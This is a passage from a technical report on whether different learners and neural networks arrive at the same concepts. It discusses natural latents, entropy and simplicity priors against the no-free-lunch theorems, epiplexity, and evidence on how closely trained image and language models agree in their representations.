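Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. *Natural latents the concepts* gives a simple example. Alice draws green and purple lines at random, copies only the green ones, and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures. You can read them off either picture, and once you know them, Alice's purple lines don't help you predict Bob's.

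The same essay has a better example of a variable that the world supplies, whether or not anyone cares about it. Two gases push against opposite sides of a movable piston until they reach equilibrium. They then have the same pressure, but their temperatures and densities can differ, so pressure is the natural latent between the two gases. Distant regions within one of the gases also share a temperature, so the natural latent between those regions is pressure and temperature together.

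Whether an object is a tree comes close to meeting both conditions if we can observe enough of the object's properties. Swaying alone doesn't show that an object is a tree, because some poles sway. But suppose eighteen unrelated properties are each true of 90% of trees and 10% of poles, and we split them into two sets of nine. A majority vote within either set will misclassify fewer than one object in a thousand.

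### Why other agents must have the information

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. They assume the agents agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. They then ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

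If Alice's latent is natural, she can. The proof is short in the exact case with finitely many possible values. Her latent A equals both f(X₁) and g(X₂). Suppose Bob's latent has the value b. By assumption, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Take any possible value a of Alice's latent, and let p be its probability given b. The probability that f(X₁) and g(X₂) both equal a is p, because they always agree, but it is also p × p, because they are independent given b. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Every value of A is thus certain or impossible given b, so b determines A.

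Therefore, if Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other. The latents may look different but contain the same information, as when one physicist records a gas's pressure and temperature and another records its temperature and density.

The converse also holds. Bob might use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, without further constraints, these are the most general conditions that guarantee translation.

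The phrase "absent further constraints" matters because the converse relies on a Bob who memorises half the data, which a learner with limited memory usually won't do. If we excluded learners that memorise this much, other latents might be translatable too, so a concept that fails the conditions isn't necessarily untranslatable.

The theorem also does not show that Bob has a separate variable for Alice's concept. In Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule model of a forest, the full state of the molecules mediates between the forest's parts. Any natural latent over those parts is therefore a function of that state, even though no part of the model corresponds to "tree".

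Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect a separate variable in many systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable recoverable from each part, so a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it. Wentworth and Lorell present these reasons as intuitions, and the reasons seem plausible for systems under pressure to use few resources.

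### Long runs of coin flips

Real data rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Write H(A | B) for the average number of bits needed to record A when B is already known. If either part of the data determines Alice's latent to within r bits, and Bob's latent leaves m bits of the connection between the parts unexplained, then

H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let A record whether heads came up at least half the time in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch can usually work this out, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so m = 0, and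 the bias must determine A to within about 0.12 bits. (The first batch determines A exactly, so a more careful version of the bound gives 0.058.)

A is easy to recover, but it accounts for only 0.9 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share, so it is far from a natural latent. The batches share this much because each gives a good estimate of the bias. The bias itself accounts for all the shared information, but no finite run determines it exactly.

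*Natural latents the concepts* calls the bias approximately natural, because either of two long runs gives a good estimate of it. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* finds that the error, measured in bits, doesn't vanish as the runs get longer. Someone who has studied one run still learns about half a bit about the bias from the other, because the second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance always gives half a bit of information. This is harmless for most purposes, since the half bit concerns finer decimal places as the runs get longer. The estimate is good to about 0.03 with 1,000 flips and to about 0.003 with 100,000.

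The length of the runs matters much more. If the parts are three single flips, a natural latent would have to be recoverable from each flip, and no useful variable can be recovered from one flip. The same coin therefore has an approximate natural latent if we divide its flips into long runs, but not if we treat a few single flips as the parts.

### Two noisy bits

Exact natural latents disappear with any noise. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, except that with probability 1% a fresh toss replaces the copy. The two bits agree 99.5% of the time and share 0.955 bits of information.

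All four combinations of 0 and 1 are possible. Suppose f(X₁) and g(X₂) always agree. Because 0 can occur with 0 and with 1, f(0) = g(0) = g(1). Because 1 can occur with 0, f(1) = g(0). So all four values are the same, and the only variable one can recover with certainty from either bit is a constant. A constant can't explain why the bits usually agree, so there is no exact natural latent.

X₁ itself is a good approximate natural latent, however. It mediates perfectly, and X₂ leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time instead, this uncertainty grows to 0.47 bits, almost half the information in X₁. A hidden fair bit explains these noisier bits more simply, if X₁ and X₂ are separate copies of it that are each wrong about 5.3% of the time. This reproduces the correlation exactly, but the hidden bit carries 0.873 bits of information about the pair, while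 X₁ and X₂ share only 0.531 bits. The simplest complete explanation of what two things share is usually bigger than what they share. An exact natural latent exists only when the recoverable part, the shared information and the simplest explanation are all the same size.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the best possible compromise between the two kinds of error for two measurements that jointly follow a bell curve. As the measurements become almost identical, the lowest level to which both errors can be reduced at once rises to about a fifth of a bit. But the information the measurements share grows without limit, so the error becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it. Noise therefore seems manageable where agents' views of the world overlap heavily, but serious where they barely overlap.

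The 2025 theorem requires each part of the data to determine the latent almost completely. A looser condition requires only that, once you know one part, the other tells you nothing more about the latent. For example, a foggy mirror and a person's goose pimples might each tell you the same small amount about the temperature, without either revealing it. In a post introducing their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a latent meeting the looser condition approximately implies the existence of one that meets the stricter condition. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw. The question is still open, and they have offered $500 for resolving it.

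### Agents who nearly agree

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* presents a counterexample in which their predictions are nearly the same but their latents are not. X₁ and X₂ are each a string of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, and Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

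By the usual measure, their predictions differ by at most about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole string, and Bob's is empty, because he thinks there is nothing to explain. A commenter asked whether this was a defect. If two theories of the brain make different predictions about one clever experiment, the result might take only a few bits to report but rightly change how scientists divide up the brain. I agree that concepts should be able to change quickly, but the counterexample still means that a system may agree closely with people on most predictions without sharing their concepts.

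*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial remedy. If a latent over a weighted mixture of models stays approximately natural as the weights change, it is approximately natural under each model separately. One can therefore test a concept by shifting confidence between rival theories and checking whether the concept stays approximately natural.

### How to cut up the data

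The definition requires someone to have first divided the data into parts. Critics of the programme objected in 2023 that the choice of division can change the answer completely. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Their positions then share information, because either position is enough to tell which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which may share no information.

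The same thing can happen with the two systems that stored trees' measurements differently. If height and girth are correlated, have equal spread and jointly follow a bell curve, their sum and difference are independent. A system that stores height and girth needs a latent variable such as "size" to explain their correlation, but a system that stores the sum and difference doesn't need one.

Wentworth replied that the world provides a preferred way to divide it into variables. Physical influences act locally, so it makes sense for each variable to describe one patch of space and time rather than a mix of distant patches. An agent's senses won't mix distant patches either. How the agent describes each patch internally doesn't matter, because the conditions depend only on information. The critics were not convinced, since a centre of mass combines distant particles and is a reasonable variable.

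Locality seems to be a good explanation of where the variables come from in camera data, which are divided by place and time before anyone has a theory about them. It is a weaker explanation for hospital records, because somebody chose the columns.

A related objection is that the definition is circular. Any one dog may have three legs, so *Natural latents the concepts* uses two random groups of a thousand or more dogs as the parts, rather than single animals, to recover the general properties of dogs. But to collect the groups, one must already know which things are dogs. The reply is that ordinary clustering programs have the same circularity but still work. They start with a guess about which points belong together, calculate the properties of each group, reassign the points, and repeat. This usually settles on one of a small number of solutions. A commenter pointed out that someone still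 has to choose which properties to compare. The essay answers that the choice hardly matters for dogs, because genomes, fur and faces all give roughly the same cluster.

### Which concepts qualify?

Wentworth and Lorell calculate errors only for the coin. They argue informally that temperature is a natural latent over distant regions of a gas, and that a die's bias is a natural latent over two long runs of rolls. The critics complained in 2023 that the programme had produced no major experiments, although Wentworth had originally developed the theory to run them. He answered that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, and that he was trying to find the right definitions before building a defensible case. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that the programme has one to ten full-time researchers and also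 lists neighbouring theories, such as Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation".

Even an everyday concept like "dog" is not redundant over atoms, because no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. One of the essay's authors agreed that this was an open problem, and suggested requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal that they belong to a dog. This doesn't work as it stands, because one can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it but no single one reveals anything. He hoped that a limit on how much information each variable can hold would rule out such encodings.

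A commenter on the essay argued that "tree" isn't a natural latent over individual trees, because two firs resemble each other in ways that "fir" explains but "tree" doesn't. "Tree" may instead be a natural latent over kinds of tree, such as fir, acacia and elm. This repair seems sensible and fits how people organise their concepts. But a full theory would then have to specify a hierarchy, and the 2025 theorem covers only one level at a time.

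There may also be too many natural latents. Three-legged grey dogs have shared properties, as does almost any other selection of dogs, and no system can learn a concept for each. The theorem ensures that two agents who have natural latents over the same parts of the world can translate between those latents, but not that the agents will choose the same parts. An agent's purposes can therefore still influence which concepts it learns, as Davis thought, though less than if agents could invent variables freely.

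Social categories fit this claim better than one might expect. Laws depend entirely on people, but many police officers, courts and citizens follow the same ones, so an observer could learn much of the law from any large group of them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that aliens studying us would therefore need to represent our laws, and couldn't change those laws by adopting different concepts. Harm is harder to assess, because no one has identified the parts of the world over which it would be a natural latent. Wentworth has said that the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but that he is less sure about human values themselves.

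### Finding the translation

If a concept does qualify, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't limit the translation's length or how hard it is to compute. The critics illustrate this with a function from cryptography that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Alice stores a string and Bob stores the function's output for that string, their variables contain the same information, but someone who can read only Bob's has no practical way to recover Alice's. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said he had begun working on how agents represent their abstractions.

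In some cases, the proof provides a method for translating Bob's latent into Alice's. Bob's model generates an example of X₁ from his latent, and Alice applies her function f to it. Since Bob's latent determines hers, the answer will be right whichever example the model generates. The translation is quick if Bob's model can generate examples quickly and Alice can classify them quickly. In the cryptographic case, Bob's model would have to unscramble the string to generate an example, so it couldn't do this quickly.

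This makes an impossibly hard translation less likely for systems that can generate data from their internal variables, such as image generators. But many networks only go from data to internal variables, and the method also requires someone to know which of Bob's variables mediates. Yudkowsky's worry about very long translations is therefore compatible with the theorem. Answering it would require showing that trained systems store natural latents in a form people can find and read.

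## Whether low-entropy structure is enough

Natural latents exist only in worlds with the right kind of regularity. In 2019 Davis suggested that a "low-entropy universe" explains why some ways of thinking work better than others despite the no-free-lunch theorems. Few people doubt that the world is regular, but it is less clear that regularity alone would give different learners the same categories. People also use "entropy" to mean at least three different things, which confuses the matter.

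### Three kinds of entropy

*Thermodynamic entropy* measures how many arrangements of a thing's molecules would look the same from outside. It is low when cream floats on coffee and high once the cream is mixed in. Thermodynamic entropy is a poor guide to categories. The gases on either side of the piston had reached equilibrium, so their entropy was as high as it could be, yet pressure and temperature summarised them very well. Coffee with cream is also easy to describe before and after mixing, but forms complicated swirls in between.

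*Shannon entropy* is a property of a probability distribution. The no-free-lunch theorems assume a uniform prior over labellings of N instances, and this prior has the maximum possible entropy, N bits. The natural latent conditions and Davis's example about job titles also use Shannon entropy.

*Kolmogorov complexity* is a property of a single string. A machine that always prints the same million patternless bits has a Shannon entropy of zero, but the string has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. A million tosses of a fair coin have a Shannon entropy of a million bits, but if every toss happens to land heads, a very short program can print the result. Davis probably had something like low Kolmogorov complexity in mind, since he worried about the lack of a canonical programming language.

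### Random labels and real ones

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case that low complexity answers the no-free-lunch theorems. It starts from the fact that a good classifier can compress labels. Suppose two people have the same photographs but only one has the labels. She can send the other a classifier, followed by just enough information to correct its predictions. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90%, that label takes log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits to send, instead of the 1 bit a yes/no label would otherwise need.

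So a small classifier that predicts well provides a short description of the labels. But there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits, and 2ⁿ ways to assign n yes/no labels, so almost no random labelling has a short description. The resulting theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over n random labels from C classes, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

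Here K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. CE(p) is its cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability it gave to the correct label). For example, suppose there are a million random yes/no labels and δ is one in a million. A classifier of 10,000 bits can then reduce its cross-entropy from 1 bit per label to about 0.99 bits at best, ignoring c. Wolpert's theorem is about unseen cases, whereas this one shows that a small classifier can't even fit the labels it has seen. A classifier of a million bits could fit those labels by memorising them.

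The theorem also provides a test, because labels that can be compressed are very unlikely to be random. Goldblum and colleagues first tried ordinary compression software on unlabelled data. It reduced collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech to 393 MB and 8.36 GB. After they shuffled the data, the same software reduced the collections only to 837 MB and 9.69 GB, so the savings came partly from the order of the data.

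They then used neural networks to compress labels. Small networks did this for most of the tables they tried, even though each table had equal numbers of cases in each class, so always guessing the same class wouldn't help. Image networks did the same for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Recording its 50,000 training labels directly takes about 21 kilobytes. The compressed version was much smaller, even counting about 2.5 kilobytes of code.

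### Reading tables as pictures

Real labels are, unsurprisingly, not random. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether data from unrelated fields are regular in the same way. They used *convolutional networks*, which are designed for photographs and detect the same local patterns all over a picture. They gave the networks tables on subjects like airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each row into a picture with one pixel per column. The networks predicted the labels well, even though it was arbitrary which pixels were neighbours.

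To explain this, they used a guarantee that depends on how far one can compress the trained network. If the compressed network takes L bits and the training data have n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a network of 10,000 bits and a δ of 1%, the margin is 5.9 percentage points with a million examples and 18.6 with 100,000. In the experiment, the guarantee nearly matched the error on new rows, so a preference for simple rules was almost enough to explain the networks' success.

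This is good evidence that one general bias can work in many fields. But somebody chose the tables because they contained something to predict, and Goldblum and colleagues admit that they can't be sure the result holds for all datasets. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, and it applies to any compressible network, whatever categories it uses. A network that had learned "leafy mass on a trunk" from the July photographs could have an excellent guarantee that wouldn't apply to photographs taken in January.

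### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

Language models also favour simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences from formulas that used the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave a sequence exponentially lower probability the longer its shortest formula was, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

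GPT-3 had read a great deal of human text, so they also tested GPT-2, an older and smaller model, before any training. They measured the complexity of a string of two symbols by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition. Even with random weights, GPT-2 produced simple strings of length 10 more often than chance would. They also generated 100,000 strings of length 100 from each source, with these average complexities:

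| Source of the strings | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Coin tosses | 98.36 | – |

The difference between untrained models and coin tosses is highly statistically significant but tiny. The design of the network lowered the average complexity score by less than 0.4, while training on text lowered it by about 37 to 52. The measure is crude, since a single wrong symbol can make a nearly regular string count as complex. Still, the result suggests that a language model's preference for simplicity comes mostly from text that people wrote, which is a rather uninteresting reason for that preference to match our idea of what is simple.

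Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, generalises the argument. A designer can allow every rule and penalise the complicated ones instead of forbidding them, so that the learner uses them only when the data require it. For example, a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ will fit a straight line to data that lie on one, if the penalty rises with the power of x. Wilson also reports a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

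He also thinks that large networks have far more weight settings that fit the data and generalise well than settings that fit the data and generalise badly. He therefore disagrees with the common view that networks generalise well because of their training procedure. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and got competitive results. If he is right, two teams with different training procedures should find similar rules more often than one might expect.

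But one of his examples shows why this doesn't determine which categories a network learns. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle can have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle learns to treat them as similar. A network trained to identify the person should instead group photographs of the same face at different angles. Both networks can be as simple as their tasks allow and still weight the same properties differently.

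### Occam's razor as a prior

The *Solomonoff prior* turns the preference for simplicity into probabilities. Each program of length L contributes 2⁻ᴸ to the probability of whatever it outputs, so each extra bit halves the contribution. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that some algorithm beats chance under this prior if there are enough instances and the number of unseen ones stays fixed. The proof uses an algorithm that guesses "yes" whenever every training label was "yes". A short program can print "yes" forever, so the all-"yes" labelling keeps a minimum share of the prior however many instances there are, while the shares of the other labellings that fit the same training data shrink towards zero. The paper calls this result "extremely weak", and the whole advantage could come from the all-"yes" labelling.

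A second result is more useful. Suppose an algorithm always chooses the simplest labelling that fits a random training sample. If the sample is a small part of a large and simply described set of instances, its error on the rest is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true labelling) / (number of training labels).

For a labelling with a complexity of 100 bits, the error would be at most about 2% after 10,000 labels. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so real algorithms can only approximate this one. The paper leaves out optimisation, the search for the input that gives a function its best value, because each trial in that search affects what the searcher observes next. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) covers optimisation.

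The sample has to be random, as another example in the 2011 paper shows. The instances are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label of each is its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, which are all labeled 0, will probably choose the rule "always 0" and be wrong about the other eight. A random sample would almost certainly have prevented this. So a preference for simplicity can lead a learner to the wrong category when its examples come from a limited range of situations, and designers can't randomly sample situations that don't exist yet.

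### Small worlds with the same entropy

The small worlds in this part are original to this report. Each object in them has three yes/no features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and four of the eight possible combinations occur, all equally often.

| | Copy world | Parity world |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | x₂ always equals x₁ | x₃ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| Combinations that occur | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
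| Shannon entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What x₁ reveals about x₂ | everything | nothing |
| Features on which two different things disagree | 1, 2 or 3 | always 2 |

Both rules are very short. In the copy world, things fall into two clusters, {000, 001} and {110, 111}, and the shared value of x₁ and x₂ is a natural latent between them. In the parity world, all things are equally far apart, as in the ugly duckling theorem, although here we count only three features.

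In the parity world, the number of tasty mornings is always even, so any two features determine the third. But no summary explains why the features go together. Suppose a variable made all three features independent, and one of its values allowed both 000 and 011. Independence would then make 001 possible too, which this world rules out. The same problem arises with any other pair, so each value of the variable could allow only one combination, and the variable would just be a list of the world's contents.

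Low entropy doesn't guarantee categories, because entropy depends on how many combinations occur and not on which ones. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight combinations, each with an entropy of 2 bits, but only six of them have two features that always match or always differ.

A world can also have too many categories. Suppose half the trees in a forest have needles and cones and the others have neither. Independently, half the trees have a number tag and stand in a straight row, and the others do neither. This world has four features and again 2 bits of entropy. If a system has room for only one yes/no category, it can group the trees by needles and cones or by tags and rows. Either grouping reduces the total squared error from 1 to 0.5.

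A larger system would learn both categories, so the tie matters little for prediction, but it still matters for goals. If a team wants to protect conifers but labels only tagged pines in rows and untagged wild oaks, both categories fit the labels, just as "warm" and "sunny" both fit the three tennis days.

### Regularities that are too hard to find

A world can be highly regular even if no feasible learner can detect the regularity. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short secret key into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes that they do. If one stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits and a short program can produce it, but a feasible learner without the key can't distinguish it from a million coin tosses.

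Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore measure information relative to a learner with limited computing time. Among all the programs P that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to record the data X. They call the length of the chosen program *epiplexity*. It measures how much structure the learner can find, and the second term measures what still looks random. For pseudorandom output, they prove that the epiplexity is almost constant and the apparent randomness almost as large as possible.

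They also trained language models on *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they soon predicted as well as possible. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and learned the most structure. The three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity can't explain the difference.

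Rule 54 also suggests that computing power can change a learner's concepts. It produces *gliders*, small patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways. A learner without enough computing power to calculate every step can still predict fairly well by tracking gliders, while one with enough needs only the rule. Finzi and colleagues found that models predicting the final row directly acquired more structure as computing power grew. Above a certain level of computing power, models that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, with a much shorter program. The researchers infer that these models had learned the rule itself.

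If so, two systems can both predict the same simple world well even though only one of them represents gliders. This supports the pessimists' suspicion that more capable systems may drop our concepts. However, predicting something like a forest from its molecules won't be feasible any time soon, and Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon. They expect that with natural data, more computing power will usually reveal more structure.

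The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games written with the final position first. Both formats contain the same information and, by the usual measures, have the same entropy and complexity. But working out the moves from the position is harder, and the models that had to do so acquired more structure. They later solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

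### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. According to the *invariance theorem*, changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. A program in one language can run in another if you add an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program. People often conclude that the choice of language doesn't matter much, which is true for very long strings.

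But we usually want to compare two rules, and then the constant can determine which one the prior favours. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in one language and "all emeralds are grue" takes 40, and these lengths are swapped in another language. The Solomonoff prior favours green by about a billion to one (2³⁰) in the first language and grue by the same odds in the second. Observing emeralds before the date can't change these odds.

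Thirty bits is also a small difference in this field. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* puts the constants in its error bound at around 100 to 500 bits, and a difference of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. With only a few hundred labels, such constants can make the bound useless. According to the paper, the effects of the language should disappear with more than about a thousand instances if the language is a "natural" one. That may well be true, but it assumes we can already tell which languages are natural.

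Designers don't need a language that is right for all possible minds, because a particular network's architecture partly serves as the language. The guarantees that Wilson uses measure a rule's length given the architecture. The results for GPT-2 suggest that training matters too. So for real systems, the choice of language is a question for experiments, which can test whether the same categories are simple for networks that differ in design and training.

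### Between the ugly duckling and the shortest program

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* brings the ugly duckling theorem and Kolmogorov complexity into one formula. It treats a predicate as a program that outputs the set of things the predicate is true of, so that the program for "white" outputs the white ducks. The program's length plays the part of energy, and a number β, the inverse of temperature, controls how much length counts. Let Z(x) be the sum of e^(−β × length) over all programs whose sets contain x, and Z(x, y) the sum over those whose sets contain both x and y. The dissimilarity of y from x is then the "work" needed to add y,

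W = −(1/β) · ln(Z(x, y) / Z(x)).

At very low temperatures, only the shortest programs count, and W becomes the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The larger of the two lengths, from x to y and from y to x, is known as the *information distance*. At β = ln 2, the weights are those of the Solomonoff prior. As the temperature rises without limit, β approaches zero, every program counts equally, and everything becomes equally similar, as Watanabe proved. (Longer programs are so much more numerous that the sums become infinite when β is below ln 2, so the paper has to cap their length.)

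A toy version with Watanabe's ducks shows the effect of temperature. Suppose "white" takes 2 bits, "not first" takes 3, and "first or not white" and "white or not white" take 6 each. At β = 0, the predicates true of both ducks in any pair have a total weight of 2. At β = ln 2, the total is 17/64 for A and B, the two white ducks, 9/64 for B and C, and 2/64 for A and C. At β = 4 ln 2, the total for A and B is about sixteen times the total for B and C.

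If we swap the lengths of "white" and "first or not white", A and C become the most similar pair at every β above zero. Which predicates are brief still depends on the language, while the temperature determines how much brevity matters. The framework shows elegantly that the ugly duckling theorem is one end of a scale, but it doesn't determine which point on the scale or which language to use. The "thermodynamics" is also an analogy and doesn't depend on the physical entropy of the objects being compared.

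### Categories that leave many traces

Low entropy makes learning possible in principle, and feasible if the regularities aren't too hard to find, but it doesn't make categories unique. The parity world shows what else could make them unique. Suppose half the patients in a hospital need insulin, and half receive it regardless of need. Insulin harms those who don't need it, and going without harms those who do. Records with one column each for need, treatment and harm are then a parity world. No column by itself predicts any other, and the patients form no clusters.

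If we add three columns that always match the one for harm, recording whether the patient collapsed, stayed longer and complained, the entropy is still 2 bits, because the harm column determines all three. But two harmed patients differ in at most two columns, as do two unharmed ones, while a harmed and an unharmed patient always differ in five. Harm is now a natural latent among the four matching columns, and their redundancy is the regularity that created the category.

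Unequal redundancy also breaks ties between possible categories. If one hidden bit determines ninety features and another determines ten, a system that can learn only one category reduces its error nine times as much by choosing the first. But redundancy depends on how the data divide into parts, and it doesn't create a gap between clusters that blend into each other, such as shrubs and trees.

Being a tree affects an object's roots, wood, leaves and growth, so there is plenty of redundant evidence that something is a tree, and a camera can record much of it. Some harms, such as poisoning, also leave plenty of redundant evidence. But if a nurse reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity and never mentions it, the records may show only that she opened it and that he wasn't her patient. A system could predict nearly everything else in the hospital without a category for what she did.

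## What trained networks show about shared concepts

If the world fixes a learner's categories, networks that differ in design, training task and random starting point should learn much the same ones, whereas their categories should differ if bias matters more. Researchers have made many comparisons of such networks since 2024, but most measure how each network arranges things relative to one another, which is easier to measure than the boundary of its category "tree".

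### Pictures and captions

At each layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation* or *embedding*. The list can be read as a point in a space like Yudkowsky's space of things, except that the network learns the axes during training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. One of their reasons was that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few.

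The main test uses 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. An image network processes only the pictures, and a language model only the captions. For each picture, the test compares the ten nearest other pictures according to the image network with the ten nearest other captions according to the language model. The score is the average fraction of items that the two lists share, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

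In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured a neighbour overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and the language model OpenLlama. That is about fourteen times chance, which is striking for a language model that has never processed a picture, but more than eight of every ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues put more weight on the trend for better language models to score higher.

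*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several claims that people often conflate. Networks' representations might share structure without that structure growing over time, and the shared structure might grow without being accurate about the world. The captions test is relevant to whether structure is shared and whether it is growing, but it can't establish accuracy, since two networks could share a mistake.

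### Scores that rise by themselves

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points instead of each point's neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that bigger networks can score higher on these even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of numbers in each representation. If two representations of n items have widths d₁ and d₂ and consist of independent random numbers with variance 1, the total squared covariance between them averages

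d₁ · d₂ / (n − 1),

not zero. With enough numbers per item, some will match by luck.

The other cause is depth. Researchers don't know beforehand which layers should match, so they usually compare every pair and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores can look quite good.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match their pictures, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search over layers. Let τ be the score that only 5% of shuffles beat. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

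Applying this to 204 pairs of image and language models lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment, a standard global measure of similarity, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations became more like those of the image models in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are.

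Global convergence is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they regard the question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The agreement about neighbours holds on either view.

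### Coarse and fine agreement

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so a picture of a church may have other large buildings as neighbours because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between pictures and captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. These scores are still far above chance, but pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in such large collections. Agreement between pictures and captions held steady when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection as it grew.

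This happens because a large collection can contain more than one good match for the same item. For a car, an image network can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of various lengths for ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes, and correlated the distances between items in the two kinds of network. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. After they reduced each class to its average, the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. They describe the networks as sharing coarse structure but not fine structure. That seems broadly right, though one of their results doesn't fit it well. Agreement reached 77–85% of the level between image networks within single classes, but only 51–58% across all the images.

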